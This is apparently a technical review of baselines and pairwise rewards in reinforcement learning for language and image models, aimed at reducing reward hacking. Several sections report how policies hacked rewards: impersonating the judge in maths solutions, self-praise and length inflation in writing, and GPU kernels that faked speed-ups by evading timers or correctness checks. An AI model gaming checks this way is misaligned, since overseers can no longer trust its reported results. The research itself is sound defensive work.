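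The models gave both versions the same score on a 1-to-7 scale in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when they compared the versions directly. The prompt allowed ties and told the judge to ignore length, and the researchers combined verdicts from both orders of presentation. Allowing ties therefore isn't enough to keep style from determining the verdict.

In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of responses from MT-Bench conversations and recorded which response each judge preferred. They then added one of the three irrelevant features to the rejected response and asked again. The preference flipped about 35 percent of the time when judges compared the responses directly, but only 9 percent of the time when they scored each response separately. Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool in comparisons, where a Llama model with 3 billion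 parameters flipped 33 percent of the time and one with 70 billion flipped 38 percent of the time.

A judge that gave every response a 6 would never flip, so a low flip rate doesn't by itself show good judgement. Tripathi and colleagues measured changes in verdicts on MT-Bench, not accuracy, so scores may be stable partly because a coarse scale also hides real differences. Training can also undo this stability if the judge gives fractional scores and GRPO magnifies the small gaps between them. Even so, the experiment shows that a policy can often win a comparison by changing only its style.

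### Image scores turned into win rates

The most informative evidence for relative rewards comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. When the reward came from UnifiedReward, a model that scores single images, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160.

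Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. The policy makes eight images for a prompt, a model picks the better image in each of the 28 pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training with this reward produced neither the dark images nor the oversaturation.

The model that compared images was not UnifiedReward, however, so it might simply have been a better judge. To test this, the researchers ran another version that kept UnifiedReward's scores and counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, although the judge still scored each image separately.

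| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the comparing model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

The first two columns of results measure how well the images match their prompts. On UniGenBench, turning scores into win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to the comparing model added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues call the relative objective the key stabilising factor. That may be true of the dark drift, but the evidence is a set of example images. The last column doesn't show the drift. If the policy trained on UnifiedReward's scores had hacked them, it should have the highest score there, but it has the lowest of the three trained policies.

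The Pref-GRPO paper attributes the hacking to an "illusory advantage". When images have very similar scores, GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences between those scores. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is larger.

This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO rescales the advantages in every group to a standard deviation of 1 whatever the rewards are. If eight images are strictly ranked, win rates give them advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, whether their scores differ by thousandths of a point or by several points. If the small gaps are noise, so is the ranking, and the update is no smaller.

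Win rates do remove the extra reward for a large lead. The previous sections used a group of four poor answers, three honest ones and one exploit. Counting a tie as half a win, the advantages are:

| Reward before GRPO's normalisation | Poor | Honest | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | −0.63 | 0.00 | +2.53 |
| Sigmoid of the difference | −0.83 | +0.38 | +2.19 |
| Win rates from the plain scores | −0.96 | +0.72 | +1.67 |

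The exploit still ranks first, but each honest answer now gets 43 percent of its advantage instead of nothing. An image that scores far above the rest because it is dark would lose its extra reward in the same way. This benefit comes from limiting large gains and doesn't require a judge that compares.

The researchers also flipped 10 percent of the comparing model's verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. This suggests that the method tolerates random noise, but doesn't show that it resists reward hacking. Random flips turn a win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w on average, which leaves the order of the images unchanged. Reward hacking depends on errors that the judge repeats, because the policy can learn to cause them.

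The tournament added a modest amount of time for small groups. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### A stored reference answer

Pref-GRPO compares each image with others from the same policy. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used a fixed baseline to train a chatbot for emotional companionship. One of their reward models, WorldPM-72B, gives each reply a single score. They fine-tuned it on pairs in which the preferred reply was usually the longer one. When they used its raw score as the reward, the policy's replies grew until they hit the maximum length.

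In another run, the reward was based on WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply was better than a good reply stored for the same prompt. Hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000, so the comparison delayed it but did not prevent it.

This experiment didn't test a judge that compares replies either. WorldPM scores each reply separately, and the usual way to turn two such scores into a probability is to take the sigmoid of their difference, as in Preference as Reward. The team trained with GRPO and a close variant. Subtracting a stored number changes nothing in GRPO, so the delay in hacking probably came from the sigmoid. Hacking started even later when the reward recorded only a win or a loss, which fits this explanation because such a reward gives nothing extra for a larger lead.

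Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge that reads both replies and reasons before choosing. With this judge, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not run to the maximum length. This would have been hard to predict from accuracy on test pairs, where the larger version of the judge scored 93.3 percent and WorldPM scored 98.0 percent. The new judge faced a stricter test, however, because it had to choose correctly with the replies shown in both orders. It also differed from WorldPM in its reasoning and its all-or-nothing verdicts, and either could explain the stable training as well as the comparison could.

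### Two solutions to the same mathematics problem

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used math problems with known answers to test a judge that reads two outputs together. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that but soon passed it. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward.

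In the standard version, the judge read one solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

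In the comparison version, the judge read two solutions that the policy had sampled for the same problem. The one it preferred earned 1 and the other 0. The researchers used seven votes instead of eight so that the total number of judgments matched the single-solution run. The policy hacked the comparison reward faster than the single-solution reward. According to Kenton and colleagues, comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge preferred, but it didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions, because other qualities also influenced its choices.

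They describe the experiment as preliminary. Neither it nor the single-solution run they compared it with set aside problems for validation, and they did not examine the resulting solutions in detail. The higher speed is also hard to interpret, because if comparison gives a clearer training signal, the policy would learn everything faster, including exploits. Testing whether the judge was easier to fool would require comparing policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, as the log-sigmoid experiments did.

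The choice of opponent may have mattered too. Two solutions from the same policy often contain the same error, and then comparing them doesn't reveal it. The problem gets worse as an exploit spreads. If 90 percent of solutions use an exploit such as impersonating the judge, only one opponent in ten is free of it. A stored solution would not deteriorate, but developers need the answer to know that the solution is correct, and if they have the answer, they could reward correctness directly.

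*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a more closely matched comparison of the two kinds of judge, on tasks without checkable answers. The researchers trained comparing judges with the same procedure as their scoring judges, then trained policies against them. Policies severely hacked the judges that answered without reasoning first. Against judges that did reason, policies earned high marks from a stronger judge, but partly by learning adversarial outputs that fooled that judge as well. Both results matched those with scoring judges, though training with comparing judges took about six times as long. In this study, whether a judge reasoned first affected the results more than whether it compared or scored.

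### An independent answer from the judge

A second answer may be more useful if it comes from somewhere other than the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve grade-school math problems, judge its own solutions one at a time without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. Zhou limited the reasoning the policy could write, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

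The false solutions also fooled other judges: three from different model families accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even when all three had to agree. Telling the original judge to recompute the solution before deciding didn't help much, and it still accepted 72 percent. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2 percent, even though the policy's solution was in view the whole time.

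A simple bound explains why this can work. Suppose that the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

P(accept | wrong answer) ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy on those problems)

Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems when it was free to reason, so the ceiling is 7 percent. The 72 percent under the recompute instruction is about ten times that, so the supposedly fresh calculation must have depended on the solution being judged.

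Zhou then used the independent method as the training reward, hiding the policy's solution from the judge while it worked. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so the method stopped the hacking, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

Here the judge uses its own answer as an answer key, not as a baseline. This helps because the judge's answer doesn't have the policy's errors or persuasive style. Another sample from the policy has both, which may be why the comparison in the DeepMind experiment exposed so little.

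The method depends on a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 candidate programs and measuring how far its approval exceeded the true success rate. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the excess fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. The DeepMind judge solved about 66 percent of its problems, so it would accept at most about 34 percent of wrong answers, though that limit is probably higher on the problems that the policy gets wrong. It would also reject correct solutions to any problem it couldn't solve itself, including those where a stronger policy has the most to gain. Essays and counselling replies have no exact match for the judge to look for.

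Kenton and colleagues had more success with a critic. The same model wrote solutions and argued that they were wrong, and as critic it received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, about two points above the single-solution version, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A critic can point to the faulty step, which the judge would have to find alone if given only a competing solution. But critics can also exploit a judge, and without a word limit, this one won almost every time by writing at length.

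### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less once we separate judges that read two outputs together from rewards that merely compare two scores.

| Experiment | Judge reads both outputs | Other output | Hacking compared with single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, win rates from scores | No | Policy's other images | Less drift to dark images |
| Images, comparing model | Yes | Policy's other images | No visible drift, but a different judge |
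| Companion chatbot, WorldPM | No | Stored good reply | Began about a third later |
| Mathematics | Yes | Policy's other solution | Faster |
| Tasks without checkable answers | Yes | Another output for the same prompt | Same pattern |

The two favourable results that kept the same judge come from judges that scored outputs without comparing them, so they are evidence for ignoring or limiting large leads rather than for comparison. In the three experiments where the judge read both outputs, hacking became less visible in one, which also used a different judge, got faster in another, and stayed much the same in the third.

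The form of the original reward could explain much of the difference between the image and mathematics results. UnifiedReward and WorldPM could keep giving higher scores as images got darker or replies got longer, and a relative reward reduced the incentive to push these traits further. In the mathematics experiment, the reward was already a share of votes between 0 and 1, so no answer could lead by a huge margin. Comparison could therefore help only by improving the judge's verdicts, and it evidently didn't improve them enough.

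Differences between judges may matter just as much. Wang trained policies against scoring judges in twelve pairings. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled by a smaller share of wrong answers in the end (rank correlation −0.69). Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that they came to accept levelled off at between 37 and 85 percent, depending on the judge. Because judges of similar size differed this much, the big improvement from Pref-GRPO's second judge could easily be due to the model rather than the format. Wang could not determine whether the judge's weakness relative to the policy also matters, so the DeepMind team's deliberately weak judge remains a possible cause of its result.

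Automatic prompt-writing has a similar problem. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) improves prompts using feedback from a model that compares two outputs. A judge flagged 37 percent of the resulting prompts for gaming the evaluation criteria, compared with 86 percent for TextGrad, a method that relies on written critiques. But the two methods differ in much more than the use of comparisons, and neither trains a policy.

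A decisive experiment would use one judge in both formats on the same problems and compare policies at equal distances from the starting model. It would also vary the answer that each response is compared against. If seeing a sound answer helps the judge spot a false one, comparing against a stored correct solution should help most late in training, when the policy's own samples no longer provide sound answers. If the main problem is that the judge must pick a winner, comparison should do the most harm on easy prompts, where nearly every pair contains two correct answers that differ only in style.

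## Choosing a naive, strong or moving baseline

The experiments in the previous section compared the policy's outputs with its other samples or with a stored good answer. Developers have four main options for the baseline: a naive fixed output, such as a refusal or an ordinary answer from the starting model; a strong fixed output, such as the best of many samples; an expert's answer; or whatever the policy currently produces.

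How much the policy learns from each depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Suppose that its outputs score about 2 at the start of training and about 6 at the end, and that a Bradley–Terry judge declares a winner. The brackets give the variance of a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Baseline (score) | Win rate early | Win rate late | Cost | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive output (0) | 88% (0.10) | 99.8% (0.002) | Almost nothing | Yes, at a low level |
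| Strong output (4) | 12% (0.10) | 88% (0.10) | Many samples or a better model, once | Yes |
| Expert's answer (7) | 0.7% (0.007) | 27% (0.20) | Expert work for every prompt | Yes, at a high level |
| Policy's own output | 50% (0.25) | 50% (0.25) | New comparisons at every step | No |

### Why an easily beaten baseline slows learning

A win-or-lose reward has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. At 50 percent this is 0.25, and at 99 percent it is about 0.01. The policy learns from differences between rewards, so if nearly every output wins, it has little to learn from. For the gradient in the second section, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

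size of the gradient ≤ standard deviation of the reward × root-mean-square size of ∇log π(y | x)

As the win rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the upper limit on the gradient falls with it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy. If we treat a policy partway through training as a new starting point, a fall in V from 0.25 to 0.01 raises this minimum by a factor of 2.9, though the actual slowdown can be much larger.

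In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B and used a high-quality reward model instead of human judgement to measure true quality. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate reward models, and it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy alone correlated negatively. The rewards were plain scores, not win rates, so the link to a saturated baseline rests on the theorem.

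A reward equal to the estimated chance of winning, p, saturates even faster than a hard win or loss. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), so a small spread s in the outputs' scores becomes a spread of about p(1 − p) · s in their rewards. As p rises from 50 to 99 percent, the variance of this reward falls by a factor of about 640, compared with 25 for a hard win or loss.

Scaling up the rewards does not solve the problem. It raises the variance but also amplifies the sampling noise, which dominates when the true gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the trends.

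GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a scaling of this kind. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that the division changes how the gradient depends on the success rate p, from p(1 − p) to its square root. As the success rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, the signal then shrinks fivefold instead of 25-fold. But at a win rate of 99 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight contain only wins and produce no update. Nearly all the remaining groups contain one loss, which gets an advantage of −2.65. If the judge picks the wrong winner in 1 percent of comparisons, many of those losses may be its mistakes.

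### Saturation as a stopping point

Slower learning can be an advantage if further gains in the reward are likely to come from exploits. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) defends saturation for this reason. Its reward is the estimated chance that the policy's response beats a stored one. On prompts where the policy is already far ahead, the reward barely changes, so training concentrates on prompts where the two responses are close.

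They also derive an approximate limit on how far one update can move the policy:

KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ (α²/2) · E[A²] · (Tr F)²

Here α is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and Tr F measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters. If A is a win-or-lose reward minus its mean, E[A²] is the reward's variance, so the limit is 25 times tighter at a 99 percent win rate than at 50 percent.

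In the three-answer example, raising the baseline for hard wins from 2.5 to 3.5 made the exploit the only answer that earned a reward. Replacing a saturated baseline with a stronger one can therefore bring back the incentive to hack.

However, saturation slows honest improvement as much as hacking. The bound in Razin and colleagues' theorem is the same whether one measures progress by the proxy reward or by true quality. If a policy reached its high win rate by exploiting the judge, only the KL penalty pushes it back towards honest answers. GRPO also removes much of the slowdown, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage about 1 in every group with both wins and losses.

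*PAIR* (2026) describes a case in which saturation was harmful. It trains agents with GRPO on a reward between 0 and 1 from a learned probe. Once every output in a group scored close to the limits, the advantages fell to nearly zero and success on the task dropped sharply. Lowering the learning rate fixed this by keeping the policy from learning to fool the probe within 500 steps. This suggests that the policy had reached the limits by fooling the probe, and that saturation then left it with little signal to change.

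Developers can also stop training once the win rate reaches a chosen level. This ends learning on every prompt at once, whereas saturation works prompt by prompt and lets the policy keep learning where it is still behind.

### Strong baselines and expert answers

A baseline that is too strong causes the same problem at the start of training. At a win rate of 1 percent, the variance is the same as at 99 percent, and 92 percent of groups of eight contain only losses.

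Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested baselines of different quality directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter writing model with PPO, paying 1 for beating a stored reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

| Reference texts | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Written by the starting model | 86.80 |
| Written by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
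| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available text for each prompt | 82.51 |

In this experiment, a baseline that was too strong did far more damage than one that was too weak. Training against the best references left the model worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues explain that wins were too rare early on, which destabilised learning. They also say that the starting model's own texts saturated the reward and halted progress, but the table offers little support for this. Training against those texts led to a score only 0.18 points below the top result, while repeated evaluations of the top model had a standard deviation of 0.23.

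One solution is to raise the baseline gradually. Each prompt has a list of references ordered from weakest to strongest, and whenever the policy beats the current reference, the next one replaces it. With this method, the average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.17 before training to 84.49, compared with 83.41 without a schedule and 83.83 with a fixed two-stage schedule. The lead over the fixed schedule is about as large as the variation between runs.

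One weakness of this method is that the baseline can get ahead of the policy by luck, because a single win raises the reference and it never moves back down. A policy with a 10 percent chance of beating a reference has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The judge's tendency to favour the first text partly counteracts this, because Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second.

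The log-sigmoid reward described earlier can also help with a strong baseline, because it stays steep even when answers score far below the reference. At a win rate of 1 percent, its slope is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the sigmoid. Because a judge that only picks the winner can't provide this signal, the method requires one whose scores reliably distinguish a bad answer from a slightly better one.

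Xu and colleagues say that a perfect answer written by a person would be the ideal reference, but that collecting one for every prompt would not scale. Their "ground truth" answers are instead the best of n samples from the starting model, as ranked by a reward model. In the first section's terms, these are opponents, not answer keys. For their companion chatbot, Zhang and colleagues used another cheap source, the preferred replies in the preference dataset.

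Xu and colleagues varied n to see how the quality of the reference affects training. The middle column below follows from symmetry. If n + 1 samples come from the same model, each is equally likely to score highest, so a new sample outscores the best of n with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Stored answer | Chance that a new sample outscores it | Overall result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 83% | 40.1 |
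| Single sample | 50% | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 17% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 9% | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 6% | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 2% | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 2% | 41.2 |

Results improved as the number of answers to choose from rose to 30, then declined slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the reward model that selects the answers, because the highest of 50 scores is more likely to be a mistake than the highest of 5. The differences are small and reported without error bars, so the decline could also be noise.

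Surprisingly, the worst of five samples made a better baseline than a single sample. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the worst sample's more consistent quality. A single sample may be excellent for one prompt and very poor for the next, so the same win rate means different things on different prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five and the best of five both vary about a third less than a single sample.

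The best-of-30 baseline gave the best result, even though a starting policy that wins only 3 percent of comparisons should learn slowly. The actual win rate was probably higher, because a different reward model scored the comparisons during training. The reward was also a probability, so two losing responses could still receive different rewards.

In the main comparison, on a 70-billion-parameter model, this method had an overall internal score of 52.3, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Results on public tests were mixed. The score rose 3.0 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning largely to less reward hacking. But they also replaced the reward model with one that reads both responses and was more accurate on their own data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the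 baseline.

Stored answers create an extra difficulty for PPO because its critic has to predict the chance of winning without the stored answer as input. Xu and colleagues found that giving the critic that answer improved results in five of six areas, including reasoning, which rose from 36.8 to 39.5.

The main cost of strong references comes before training. Lei and colleagues spent about $609 on outside models and 76 GPU hours to build their dataset, and then about $54 on the judge for each training run.

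### The policy's own outputs as the baseline

A moving baseline made from the policy's current outputs needs no stored answers and never becomes too easy or too hard. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on examples. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of texts, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. A judge compares every text with this reference. Each text gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, with no further normalization.

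A text's advantage, averaged over the random choice of reference, rises in proportion to the number of other texts in the group that it beats, so the incentive is the same as in a full tournament but requires far fewer comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses the same shortcut and presents each pair in both orders, which takes 2(n − 1) comparisons for n outputs. For a group of 16, that is 30 comparisons instead of 240.

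A random reference may be exceptionally good or bad, and then nearly all the advantages have the same sign and barely distinguish better texts from worse ones. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a group if the absolute value of its average advantage is above 0.6. This could remove many groups. If the judge ranked 16 texts consistently and the reference counted as losing to itself, the filter would discard the group for 7 of the reference's 16 possible ranks. A less consistent judge would split wins and losses more evenly, so the filter would discard fewer groups.

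Jia and colleagues considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference. They rejected this because the policy improves so much during training that an old text soon becomes easy to beat. Their judge also only compares pairs, so they would have needed another model to score all the texts and find the best one. They give no results for this alternative.

They compared the trained model, Writing-Zero, with the same base model trained by GRPO on the scores of an ordinary reward model:

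| Model | WritingBench | In-house test | Mean length of response | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Reward-model scores with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Model fine-tuned on examples | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

Redundant explanations are passages in which the model justifies or praises its own text, much like the exploit in the three-answer example. The model trained on scores wrote seven times as much of this as Writing-Zero, and some of its responses turned into gibberish early in training. It still got the highest WritingBench score, which Jia and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. It ranked below Writing-Zero on the in-house test, which they found to agree well with human judgements.

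This is a large reduction in reward hacking, but the judge and the baseline changed together. Better overall accuracy probably doesn't explain it, because the comparing judge chose correctly in only 57.5 percent of the in-house creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7 percent for the ordinary reward model. But the comparing judge also wrote a critique before deciding, and its verdict was +1 or −1 regardless of the size of the lead. Either difference could have reduced the self-praise without a moving baseline. Replacing the random reference with a stored text, while keeping the same judge and verdicts, would separate these causes.

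The advantage was smaller when both methods started from a model that could already write well. In 166 human comparisons, the model trained with the moving baseline won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A moving baseline also hides whether the policy is improving. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse this for rewards that depend on the other outputs in a group. In a group of K outputs, GRPO's expected update follows the gradient of

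(expected reward of the output) − (1/(K − 1)) · (expected total reward of the other outputs)

A group's win rates always add up to the same total, so the expression equals K/(K − 1) · w plus a constant, where w is an output's expected win rate. The policy keeps moving towards outputs that beat its current ones, but the group's average reward stays the same. Developers who train this way therefore need a separate fixed baseline or an outside test to measure progress, as Jia and colleagues had.

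The constant variance of 0.25 can also be misleading, because a judge that picks at random between equally good texts produces the same variance. Random picks become more likely as the policy's outputs grow more alike. Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns differences in reward between outputs, so these random verdicts don't count as useful variance.

A group baseline can counteract a reward for variety. Suppose each output earns a bonus for differing from the others. An unusual output then raises the other outputs' rewards along with its own, which raises the group mean that is subtracted from its reward. Gao and colleagues show that with two outputs per prompt the bonus cancels completely, and with eight it keeps only 3/7 of its proper weight.

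They tested this on survey questions, where the policy was supposed to reproduce the range of human answers. With two samples per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each output with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08. The proof in the second section doesn't cover this case because the baseline depends on the output being scored.

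A moving baseline has no fixed outside reference, so the judge's errors can shift it without limit, and the policy may be able to manipulate it. Nash learning, described earlier, compromises by using a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent.

### Why middling opponents are the most informative

Evaluation involves a similar choice, because many benchmarks rank models by comparing each with one fixed model, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They used five judges and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

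With one judge, the correlation was 0.505 for the best anchor and 0.200 for the worst, a difference of about 0.30. With the other four judges, the difference was between 0.18 and 0.23. When every model was compared with every other, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18, so the choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

Models near the top or bottom of the ranking generally made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts reveal nothing about how the other models compare. If a share f of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, the share of pairs that the prompt can separate is about

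2f(1 − f)

The chance that two randomly chosen models get different results against the anchor is largest when half the models beat it. For a win-or-lose reward, this chance is twice the reward's variance. The actual verdicts also included ties and degrees of preference. With o3 as the anchor, 45 percent of comparisons were informative, compared with 61 percent for o3 Mini, the best choice.

The previous section applied the same formula to pairs of solutions from one policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead ranked finished models and trained none, so their results do not show how much a bad baseline harms a policy. They add that the anchor has to get stronger if the models being compared do, which is the idea behind the rising references in *Writing-RL*. They also found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. Developers could run a similar check before training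 by measuring how often the starting policy beats each candidate baseline.

### Weak references that expose errors in the reward

A reference can also help developers find mistakes in the proxy reward, even if the reference performs poorly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a human-written reward that a policy can exploit. They train a policy on it, collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the reward. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process.

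The correction stays close to zero where the original reward agrees with the preferences. Where they disagree, the method mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one. This suits reward hacking, where the usual error is a reward that is too high.

The three-answer example shows why a weak reference can be enough to expose an exploit. The proxy gives the exploit 7 points and the poor answer 2, but a person who compares them would prefer the poor answer, so the exploit's score must be too high. If the exploit were slightly better than the poor answer, the person's preference would match the proxy's ranking, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

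Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic policy, insulin treatment and traffic control, and on a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. A flaw in the grid world's original reward makes the tomatoes look watered whenever the agent visits a sprinkler. In all four environments, the repaired reward produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. Replacing the usual reference with a randomly initialised policy made little difference. Their explanation is that the reference has to visit situations that the hacking policy avoids, and that this coverage matters more than the reference's quality.

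The preferences came from the true reward through a Bradley–Terry model, so these tests did not include a judge that the policy could fool. The reward also never compared the policy against the reference as an opponent, so the random policy's success doesn't mean that a random baseline would work for training on win rates. The method still needed a proxy reward with some useful information. It did not recover near-optimal performance when the researchers started from a random reward in the grid world.

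## Rewards for measured gains in speed and prediction

For some tasks, developers can measure the gain over a baseline by running something instead of asking a judge. They can time a new program against an old one, or check how much a piece of reasoning helps a model predict real text. Tricks that fool judges, such as a confident tone, don't work on these measurements, but a program can still exploit flaws in the timing or the tests.

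### Running time as a reward

A kernel is a small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks in which a language model has to write a faster version of a reference program. The references use PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. If the new program gives the same outputs, its score is

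speed-up = reference program's running time / new program's running time

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on this ratio, with a score of 0 for programs that failed or gave wrong outputs. The reference matters less than it seems to because the training used GRPO. All programs for one task share the same reference time, so it scales every reward in the group equally, and GRPO cancels that scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, a reference that is twice as slow doubles every speed-up but leaves every advantage unchanged.

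The reference still supplies the correct outputs, and the researchers ran it alongside each candidate in random order so that a warmed-up GPU would not favour either program. They also put earlier programs and their speed-ups into the prompt for the model to compare. This raised the average speed-up from 2.41 with ordinary GRPO to 3.12.

The ratio has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as the measured time approaches zero. Suppose that the reference takes 10 milliseconds, and compare the ratio with two other ways of scoring the same times:

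| Measured time | Speed-up | Logarithm of speed-up | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms (no gain) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 ms | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 ms | 10 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 0.01 ms (false) | 1,000 | 6.91 | 99.9% |

The plain ratio gives 110 times as much reward for going from 1 ms to the false result as for going from 10 ms to 1 ms. The logarithm gives twice as much, and the share of time saved gives a ninth as much. The logarithm also turns the ratio into a subtraction, log(reference time) − log(new time), so the invariance proof applies to it directly.

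GRPO caps the advantage of a lone outlier, but the outlier shrinks the differences between the other programs' advantages. In a group of eight with one false speed-up of 1,000, real speed-ups of 1 and 2 differ in advantage by only about 0.003. Li and colleagues limit the outlier's effect by standardising the rewards and clipping them at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. They chose 1.5 because a speed-up of that size is already significant, although the limit applies to the standardised reward and not to the speed-up. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same group, clipping also can't restore the differences between the real speed-ups, because standardising has already shrunk them.

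### False speed-ups and their repair

In the first version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 programs sent work to parallel GPU queues that the timer did not measure, which produced an apparent overall 18-fold speed-up. Other programs postponed the calculation until the timer had stopped, made the problem smaller, or returned stored results from earlier inputs. GitHub users, not the researchers, spotted the postponed calculations.

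Search without any training can also find such flaws. In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, but outsiders could not verify them. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user had found the exploit by examining some of the programs.

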